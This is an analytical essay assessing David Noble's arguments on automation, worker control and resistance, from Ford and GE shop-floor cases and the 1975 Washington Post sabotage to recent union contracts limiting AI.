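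A trial at Ford is better evidence of what managers wanted, because it compared two ways of programming the same numerically controlled machines. Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor, spent a few hours teaching two machinists to write programs with a calculator and a tape punch. For three typical parts, their programs cost a fifth as much as those from the programming office and took a quarter of the time. Ford used Kuhn's method in its Dearborn tool and die shop for a year and a half. As contract talks approached, the United Auto Workers insisted that workers keep the programming. Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to go back to the office method.

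Noble's account of the trial in *Forces of Production* depends heavily on Kuhn, who was still angry about it. If Kuhn was right about the costs, Ford gave up a cheaper method to keep a bargaining advantage. The trial also shows that numerical control did not have to take programming away from machinists.

B. Kuttner, who ran a computer tool and die company in Michigan, made the same point against Noble in a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that he had never seen a shop switch successfully to numerical control without an experienced machinist in charge. He argued that in small shops the machinist now planned the cutting as well as doing it, which was the opposite of deskilling. He claimed that about 90 per cent of the machines were in job shops, most of them tiny.

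James Fallows, who had reviewed *Forces of Production* for the magazine, disputed that number. He cited a 1983 inventory in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of all machine tools and the same share of numerically controlled ones. By that count, numerical control was no more concentrated in big plants than machine tools in general. Fallows added that prices were falling and that the smallest shops were increasing their share. He found Noble's history masterful but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

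Noble's testimony supports that conclusion more than he seems to have noticed. He told Congress that Japanese and German companies had taken much of the American market with simpler, cheaper machines that gave the shop floor more control. In 1978 the United States imported more machine tools than it exported for the first time since the nineteenth century. So American manufacturers did eventually lose sales because of their designs, though it took decades. Their Japanese and German competitors were capitalist firms too, so the profit motive does not always lead managers to take control away from workers. Noble proved that there was a choice of designs, but not that employers will always choose the one that is worse for workers.

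### The experiment at Lynn

Noble's most famous example of managers who preferred control to efficiency is the General Electric aircraft engine plant at Lynn, Massachusetts. In the late 1960s, the plant's new numerically controlled lathes were delaying production. In a note to chapter 4, Noble says the company let workers run the area without foremen, and that output and quality then rose "by all indicators" while scrap, absenteeism and conflict fell. Top management abolished the scheme after little more than a year, when the union asked to extend it, because they feared losing control.

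His longer account in *Forces of Production* is quite different. The company's Pilot Program ran from the autumn of 1968 until 1975. It began with 21 operators and three leaders, who received a 10 per cent bonus. In June 1970 the workers took over scheduling, assigning work and much of the paperwork, and Noble writes that output and machine use improved immediately. According to one manager's figures, which the union later quoted, the company saved a net $190,000 that year. In 1971 the company expanded the programme to about sixty people.

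The following year, the company told the union that labour costs had not fallen significantly and that neither machine use nor quality had improved. A General Motors executive who visited that summer was impressed by what he heard about scrap and rework. He also reported that absenteeism was rising, and that the managers could not prove any savings because nobody had established a firm baseline. The union had asked for baseline figures at the outset, and General Electric had said they weren't available.

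Managers at headquarters were worried about control. In a May 1971 memorandum, Don Sorenson, who was responsible for employee relations across the company, asked what it would mean to delegate "management responsibilities to hourly employees, especially in a unionized plant", and whether the company was paying too much. By 1974 the company had brought the foremen back. Results got worse, and managers treated this as proof that the workers could not manage themselves.

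The Lynn case is therefore good evidence that workers could run complicated machinery without a foreman, and that this alarmed their employer. It is weaker evidence that the company knowingly sacrificed efficiency. Noble's longer account is a better source than the short one in *Progress Without People*, which leaves out the years of argument over the results.

### From investment to prosperity

Even if employers choose machines for bad reasons, everyone might still benefit. Noble thought every step in the usual argument for this was unreliable. As he sets it out in chapter 5, rewards for the rich lead them to invest in new equipment, the equipment raises productivity, higher productivity makes firms more competitive, and competitive firms make the country prosperous.

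Noble starts with investment. People with money look for the highest return, which may come from property or financial speculation instead of production. For example, steel companies were leaving steel, and oil companies had bought circuses.

New equipment may not raise productivity. Noble cites a survey of 200 banks and financial institutions in 26 countries whose senior managers were generally disappointed with the returns on their technology. He also quotes Henry Miley, a retired Air Force general, who told Congress in 1980 that when he asked whether the service's automation programmes had made any product cheaper, the answer was "well, no".

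Noble's other argument about productivity is a sum. John Simpson of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, had estimated that direct labour, meaning the people who actually make the product, accounted for about 10 per cent of costs in metalworking. Materials accounted for 55 per cent and overhead for 35. A company that got rid of every production worker would therefore save at most 10 per cent, before paying for the machines. It would save more by cutting its materials bill by a fifth. Yet Simpson found that managers and engineers spent about 75 per cent of their cost-cutting effort on labour. (Noble put it at 80 per cent when he spoke to Shorrock and Selvaggio.)

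Part of the imbalance has an ordinary financial explanation. Suppose a company has sales of $100 and costs of $95, including $9.50 for direct labour. If it could eliminate that labour cost for nothing, its profit would nearly triple, from $5 to $14.50. Saving ten per cent of costs can matter a great deal to the owners, even if it makes little difference to the price of the product. Labour's share was also higher in some industries, and Noble quotes a consultant who put it at 10 to 25 per cent of manufacturing costs.

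Noble then argues that higher productivity does not guarantee competitiveness, because customers also care about quality, design and service. He adds that nobody had noticed prices falling. This is a poor test in a period of high inflation, when a product's price could rise even as it became cheaper relative to everything else.

The last link, from competitive firms to a prosperous country, mattered most to Noble. He rejected it because companies could now move abroad, which was also his objection to Ricardo. Countries then competed for them by offering tax breaks and cheap, obedient labour. At a conference of economists who put competitiveness above everything, Noble suggested reintroducing slavery. They refused, and he concluded that societies can put some things beyond economic calculation if they fight hard enough.

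Noble is right that a company and its home country can have different interests. But he goes too far when he says that countries prosper most by lowering their standard of living. West German machine-tool companies were beating their American competitors at the time, even though West German labour was not cheap.

Noble's doubt that automation raises productivity also conflicts with his claim, in the same chapter, that it destroys jobs on a huge scale. If a factory makes the same amount with far fewer people, its output per worker has gone up. He could reply that some of the work had moved to programmers and repair staff, but that would mean some of the jobs had moved there too, rather than being destroyed.

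### Who got the gains?

Noble next uses official American figures to compare what manufacturing workers produced with what they earned over about thirty years of automation. Output per hour rose by 115 per cent, while earnings, adjusted for inflation, rose by 84 per cent. Workers' pay for each unit of output therefore fell by about 14 per cent (184/215 = 0.86).

Workers' pay rose more slowly than their output, but it did rise, so Noble is wrong to conclude that they were "producing more for less". The increase of 84 per cent in thirty years is about 2 per cent a year, far more than the Lancashire weavers could have expected. Unlike the weavers, American factory workers had strong unions for most of this period. The figures support a complaint about how companies shared the gains, but they do not show that automation made the average worker poorer.

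He then says that company profits after tax rose by 450 per cent, more than five times as much as workers' real earnings. He says the pay figure is adjusted for inflation but does not say whether the profit figure is. If it is not, the comparison is badly wrong. American consumer prices rose to roughly three and a half times their earlier level over those thirty years, so a 450 per cent rise in dollar profits would be a real rise of only about 50 to 60 per cent, less than the rise in pay. He also compares total profits, which grow as the economy grows, with the earnings of individual workers.

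His point about working hours is stronger. Sociologists in the 1950s and 1960s worried about how workers would fill their new leisure, but the working week stayed at about forty hours or got longer. Noble quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who thought Americans might have avoided some unemployment by working shorter weeks if their wages had risen faster.

### Did unemployment keep rising?

Noble expected unemployment to keep rising. In his introduction, he calls Canada's long climb to about 11 per cent "structural, a persistent trend". He thought the newest computers would make it worse.

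The trend did not persist, so Noble's argument failed as a forecast of total unemployment. Canada's official rate was about 6 per cent in 2007 and between 5 and 6 per cent in 2019 and 2022. In the United States, where Leontief had pointed to a rise from 2 per cent in 1945 to over 9 per cent in 1982, unemployment was about 4 per cent in 2000 and below that in 2023. Computers spread through almost every workplace in those years. Noble was right that the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, but the figures he used to establish the trend left them out too.

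A low national unemployment rate is little comfort to a fifty-year-old machinist whose plant has closed and who can find only a worse job. Noble insists in chapter 5 that there is no common way to add up the costs and benefits of automation, because they fall on different people. He cites a Louis Harris poll from the early 1980s in which company executives were 39 percentage points more optimistic about factory automation than factory workers were. The poll measured expectations, and many of the workers may have been too pessimistic about jobs in general, though they may have been right about their own.

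## What did Noble ask workers and intellectuals to do, and can it work?

By the early 1980s many unions agreed with Noble that employers choose their machines, and wanted a say in the choice. Scandinavian unions had signed contracts about new technology, and the American Machinists hoped to copy them. In chapters 2 and 3 of *Progress Without People*, Noble argues that this approach was failing. Officials and researchers were negotiating agreements, sitting on committees and designing better machines for the future, while employers kept installing the machines they already had.

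### Agreements instead of refusals

American printers, dockers and refinery workers fought automation in the 1950s and early 1960s, and the printers demanded a veto over new systems. According to Noble, the unions in all three industries eventually accepted management's right to choose the machines in return for compensation and job protection for some members. Stan Weir, who had opposed the West Coast dockers' agreement of 1960, said such deals "run interference for the new technology".

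Workers rebelled again in the late 1960s. At Lordstown, General Motors' most automated assembly plant, they walked out without union approval and disrupted production. At Volvo in Sweden, annual labour turnover passed 50 per cent. Employers responded with schemes to make jobs more varied, and in 1973 an American government task force recommended letting workers take part in decisions. Noble thought these schemes gave workers participation in place of power.

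The technology agreements came out of the same unrest. In 1969 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union began working with the Norwegian Computing Centre, and their project led to local and national agreements that gave unions a formal role in decisions about new technology and created "data" shop stewards to police it. Noble admitted this went further than American contracts, which only protected workers from the consequences. But he found that unions rarely used the agreements to stop a machine. At Kongsberg, which had one of the earliest agreements, management rejected the union's demand to negotiate all changes in advance, and the workers faced mass layoffs. In England the researcher Barry Wilkinson found that employers and unions reached agreements only after the machines had arrived.

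This is good evidence that the agreements were weak. Noble also suspected that they did harm by making workers less willing to resist, but he had less evidence for that. He did not compare plants that had agreements with similar plants that had none, where management might have installed the same machines with even less trouble.

Noble was harder on the Machinists than they deserved. Their Technology Bill of Rights, which came out of a 1981 conference he attended, called for a tax on machines that displaced workers, a share of the savings for those who remained, and an "absolute right" for workers to participate in decisions about new technology. Noble complains that the union gave no hint of how it would oppose a harmful machine. Yet the conference's recommendations, which he reprints in an appendix, include making disputes over new technology "a strikable issue". He was right about the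 union's general aim, which the same appendix describes as "not to block the new technology".

Noble also had doubts about the search for better machines. Once people understood that technology was political, he argued, they could either try to stop the present machines while they built up their power, or decide that anything was possible and start designing alternatives. Researchers preferred to design alternatives. In Scandinavia, for example, some began a long project called UTOPIA to develop a worker-friendly printing system. Noble told Shorrock and Selvaggio that putting such designs into general use would take a social revolution and a break with a hundred years of engineering practice. He still wanted people to work on them, provided that workers were ready to strike for them now.

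### Four attempts to say no

Noble thought some workers had found a better method, and his main examples had quite different results:

| Place | What workers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas Aerospace, England, 1980–81 | Shop stewards across the company coordinated a refusal of new computer-aided equipment | The refusal held for nearly a year at some sites and 18 months at one. It won several good local agreements but no company-wide negotiations |
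| City of Bergen, Norway | City employees allied with the specialists who designed the city's computer systems | They won a moratorium on new systems until management produced a long-term plan |
| Copenhagen Business School | Clerical workers won the right to reject any new system after a three-month trial | They had kept out all new equipment when Noble wrote |
| Farum, Denmark, 1982 | Municipal workers struck for a veto | They gave in after their central union and the government threatened to cut off the city's funds |

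The two clearest successes, Bergen and Copenhagen, were won against public employers, which could not move abroad. Lucas, by contrast, could move work between its plants. Workers at its Birmingham site concluded that if they were the only ones to refuse a machine, the company would put it somewhere else. They decided to allow new equipment in but block anyone from using or removing it until management negotiated. Noble admired this plan but does not report its results.

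The Copenhagen case also shows that Noble did not oppose every formal agreement. The clerks' agreement worked because it let them refuse. How long it worked is unclear. Noble wrote in 1983 that the clerks had succeeded "so far", and he left those words in the 1995 edition without updating them.

### The attack at the Washington Post

Noble's most troubling example is the sabotage at the Washington Post. Before dawn on 1 October 1975, several press operators seized the foreman on duty, and one held a screwdriver to his throat. They then disabled all nine presses and started a fire. The union's president called the attack "temporary insanity", but Noble agreed with the newspaper's managers that the men had planned it.

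Craig Simpson, a former transit union officer, describes what followed in *The Washington Post Strike at the Crossroads, December 1975* (2012). He puts the damage at no more than $270,000, although the Post sued for $25 million. The paper missed one day and then used non-union printers. In December it began to hire permanent replacements, and by February 1976 the other unions were going back to work. Fourteen press operators later received sentences ranging from fines to a year in jail. Their local union never recovered and ceased to exist after the city's other daily, the Washington Star, closed in 1981.

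Noble writes that the attack was "inescapably doomed", but only because the press operators had to fight alone and too early. Simpson reports, however, that the other unions at the Post went on strike or respected the picket line, except for the Newspaper Guild, which represented the journalists. Guild members voted three times to keep working, partly because of the attack. The former Post reporter Eugene Meyer recalls in CJR's *Lessons from a Washington Post labor dispute* (2019) that the violent start dominated their debates. Simpson doubts that the damage alone decided the strike, because press operators had damaged a few presses in 1973 and the Post had settled quickly. Even so, the attack made it harder for the strikers to win over the colleagues whose support they most needed.

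Noble also says that computerized "cold type" threatened the press operators' jobs. It more directly threatened the printers, who set type in molten lead. Fifth Estate's *Strike & Sabotage at Wash. Post* reported that in the months before the contract expired, the Post took a hard line on "manning clauses", the work rules on staffing. Cold type probably mattered more as a reason the strike failed. The Post had trained non-union staff to use it, and Simpson thinks the press operators did not understand how easily managers could now produce a newspaper without them.

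This is awkward for Noble, because he expected new technology to make such action more effective. He hoped that similar computers would unite workers in different industries. He also argued that the new systems were expensive and unreliable, so managers depended more on the workers who ran them. He thought workers had to act soon, before companies got the systems working properly. A manager at a Connecticut factory told him that workers will "always find a way to beat you". That may have been true of a half-finished factory system, but at the Post the new equipment made the skilled workers easier to replace.

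Noble reports other sabotage in France, the Netherlands and the United States. He shows that it happened and sometimes held up production, but he does not show that it saved anyone's job in any of these cases.

### Five tasks for intellectuals

Noble thought it would be presumptuous to write a programme for workers. He addressed his recommendations to his likely readers, people with time to think and access to the media, and gave them five tasks.

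Their first task was to shift the burden of proof. Critics of a new machine usually have to prove that it will do harm, while its promoters can take the benefits for granted. Noble wanted promoters to prove the benefits before going ahead, and critics to have to show only that the usual assumptions were doubtful. Requiring such proof is fair when an employer asks particular people to give up their jobs for a general good. It would be very strict as a rule for all machines, since most benefits can't be proved in advance.

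The next task was to make it respectable to say no to new technology. Noble pointed out that societies already limit technology for other reasons. In April 1983 the US Supreme Court had ruled that states could halt the building of nuclear power plants on economic grounds, and he wondered whether a state might ban robots until it had dealt with unemployment. He also proposed "employee impact statements", modelled on environmental impact statements. An electrical worker at General Electric had given him the argument for them when he said, "We protect the fish, why not the people?" Before introducing a new method, an employer would have to assess its likely problems and offer solutions.

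Noble does not say who would judge the employer's solutions or whether anyone could reject them. In the United States, a government agency that publishes an environmental impact statement can usually go ahead with a harmful project anyway. Unless workers could refuse, Noble's version would have the same fault he found in the Norwegian agreements.

Intellectuals were also to develop the means of resistance, which included deciding which technologies to oppose. Noble suggests four grounds:

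- The machine degrades people or reduces their freedom, with no economic or other benefit to make up for it.
- Its technical or economic value is doubtful, and it causes serious social problems.
- It works and makes money, but it is destructive for society as a whole.
- Management depends on it heavily.

The last of these would let workers block a harmless machine because doing so would hurt their employer. Unions time strikes in much the same way, but blocking harmless machines fits badly with Noble's defence of the Luddites as people who opposed machines because of what those machines did to them.

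The remaining tasks were to imagine a different future without neglecting the present, and to stop expecting machines to save or ruin society. "Technology has never really been the problem, nor will it ever be the solution," Noble writes on page 66. He thought the problem was who held power, and he wanted people to eventually put technology aside, return to politics, and aim for a "human-centred society" rather than a human-centred technology.

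Noble's model was Lord Byron. Before his February 1812 speech against a bill to hang frame-breakers, Byron worried that his friends would think him "half a frame-breaker", and he moderated what he said. The Lords received the speech well but passed the bill by a large majority. Byron then wrote, in an anonymous poem in the *Morning Chronicle*, that "Stockings fetch better prices than lives". Noble took the episode to mean that intellectuals should stop being polite. The poem did not save anyone from hanging either, but it left the frame-breakers with a famous defender.

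### Who pays for a refusal?

A company may move if its workers refuse new machines, but Noble thought it might well move even if they accepted them. The Lucas workers in Birmingham expected to lose jobs either way, so they thought they might as well fight. That makes sense where a plant is likely to close anyway, but it is a poor reason to refuse a machine that might keep the plant open.

Resistance may also hurt other people. Denmark's central unions opposed a veto because they thought it would make firms less competitive and destroy more jobs than it saved. Noble answers that displaced workers already suffer for everyone else's progress, and that its supporters have not shown that everyone else gains. But workers who defend their jobs can shut out people who never had the chance to hold them. The Post's press operators were overwhelmingly white in a mostly Black city. Simpson notes, as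 Noble does not, that their replacements were mainly African American, with a few women, and that the Post used this to turn the public against the strike.

Noble says less about violence and the law. He reports the case of Ulrich Briefs, a computer scientist whom the German trade union confederation dismissed for "Luddism" after he talked publicly about sabotage. Pressure from union members got him reinstated within two months. Briefs argued that capitalists were the real saboteurs because they routinely destroy equipment when they retool or close plants. That is a reasonable complaint about lost livelihoods, but it does not excuse the men at the Post for putting a weapon to a foreman's throat. Noble quotes a slogan of the time, "Smash machines, not people". The men did not follow it, and he never says that they were wrong to threaten the foreman.

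David Bennett, the national director of health and safety at the Canadian Labour Congress, raised a different objection in his review of Noble's book for the *Canadian Book Review Annual*. He praised its economic analysis and its portrait of engineers and executives, but found its argument about resistance "opaque and puzzling" because Noble seemed to treat every attempt to turn spontaneous resistance into a political programme as a sell-out. Bennett is a little unfair, since Noble writes that present action and plans for the future "must be joined", and praises the workers in Bergen for using their moratorium to write their own policy. But Noble never explains what kind of organisation could connect one refusal with the next without becoming the sort of union he distrusted.

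### Later Luddites

Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) offers more of a programme. Loeb, in *Specters of Ludd*, describes it as more a manifesto than a history. Mueller wants "to make Marxists into Luddites" and critics of technology into Marxists. He calls for a "decelerationist politics" to slow technological change while workers build up their organisations. He looks well beyond the factory, and counts many computer hackers as Luddites because they use their skills against corporate control.

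Loeb compares the book with Noble's and thinks the two go well together because both treat machine-breaking as a common tactic, used by many workers besides the original Luddites. He also recalls Chellis Glendinning's 1990 neo-Luddite manifesto, which called for dismantling computer and genetic engineering technologies. In his view, the neo-Luddites left behind half a shelf of books but no lasting movement.

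The journalist Brian Merchant retells the history of the English risings in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). In *we should all be luddites now*, Karpf says he thinks specialists already accept this history, and that Merchant's contribution is using it to challenge the wider story of technological progress. Karpf compares the book with Kirkpatrick Sale's *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), which a critic at the technology magazine *Wired* harshly criticized.

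### Contracts on automation and AI

Unions have since won stronger agreements than the ones Noble criticised. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work, though writers could use it if the company agreed. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their six-year contract, ratified in 2025, kept a ban on fully automated equipment and let ports bring in partly automated machinery if they protected union jobs.

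Noble was right that workers need the power to stop work, because both unions went on strike before they signed. But he was too pessimistic about what a formal agreement could then do. The writers also got their limits before studios relied on AI for scripts, whereas the English agreements of Noble's day came after the machines had arrived.

Two other contracts, both from 2026, are too recent to show how many jobs they will save. The American teachers' union AFT (2026) lists an agreement at Eastern Illinois University that forbids layoffs "as a direct result" of using generative AI. The university could still leave posts empty when people retire, or blame a layoff on its budget. A Washington bookshop's contract has a broader clause. According to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*, AI may enhance the staff's work but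 cannot "replace or displace" human labour. That is close to what Noble wanted, but the contract covers only seven workers.

The kind of participation Noble distrusted has also returned. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes an agreement that gives workers input into the health company's decisions about AI. Their input can improve a system, since nurses may notice dangers that its designers miss, but Noble would have asked whether workers could also reject the system.

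Some employers still introduce the technology first. Phillips, in *WHAT WE'RE READING*, relays a story about a reporter in Tacoma, Washington, who found a lifeless version of a colleague's article with his byline removed. The staff eventually learned that their employer, McClatchy, had run it through a new AI rewriting tool. Their union then made AI a central issue in its contract campaign. In Ontario, public-sector unions have proposed AI clauses in contract talks, but Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) cites an arbitration ruling as a sign of employers' resistance.

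American policy groups now share Noble's concern with workers' power, but want to build it through bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers deploy AI. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* adds that high union membership is sometimes not enough, and recommends bargaining for a whole industry at once. An industry-wide contract would address part of the problem the Lucas workers met in Birmingham, because a company could not escape it by moving a machine to another plant in the same country, though it could still move the work abroad.
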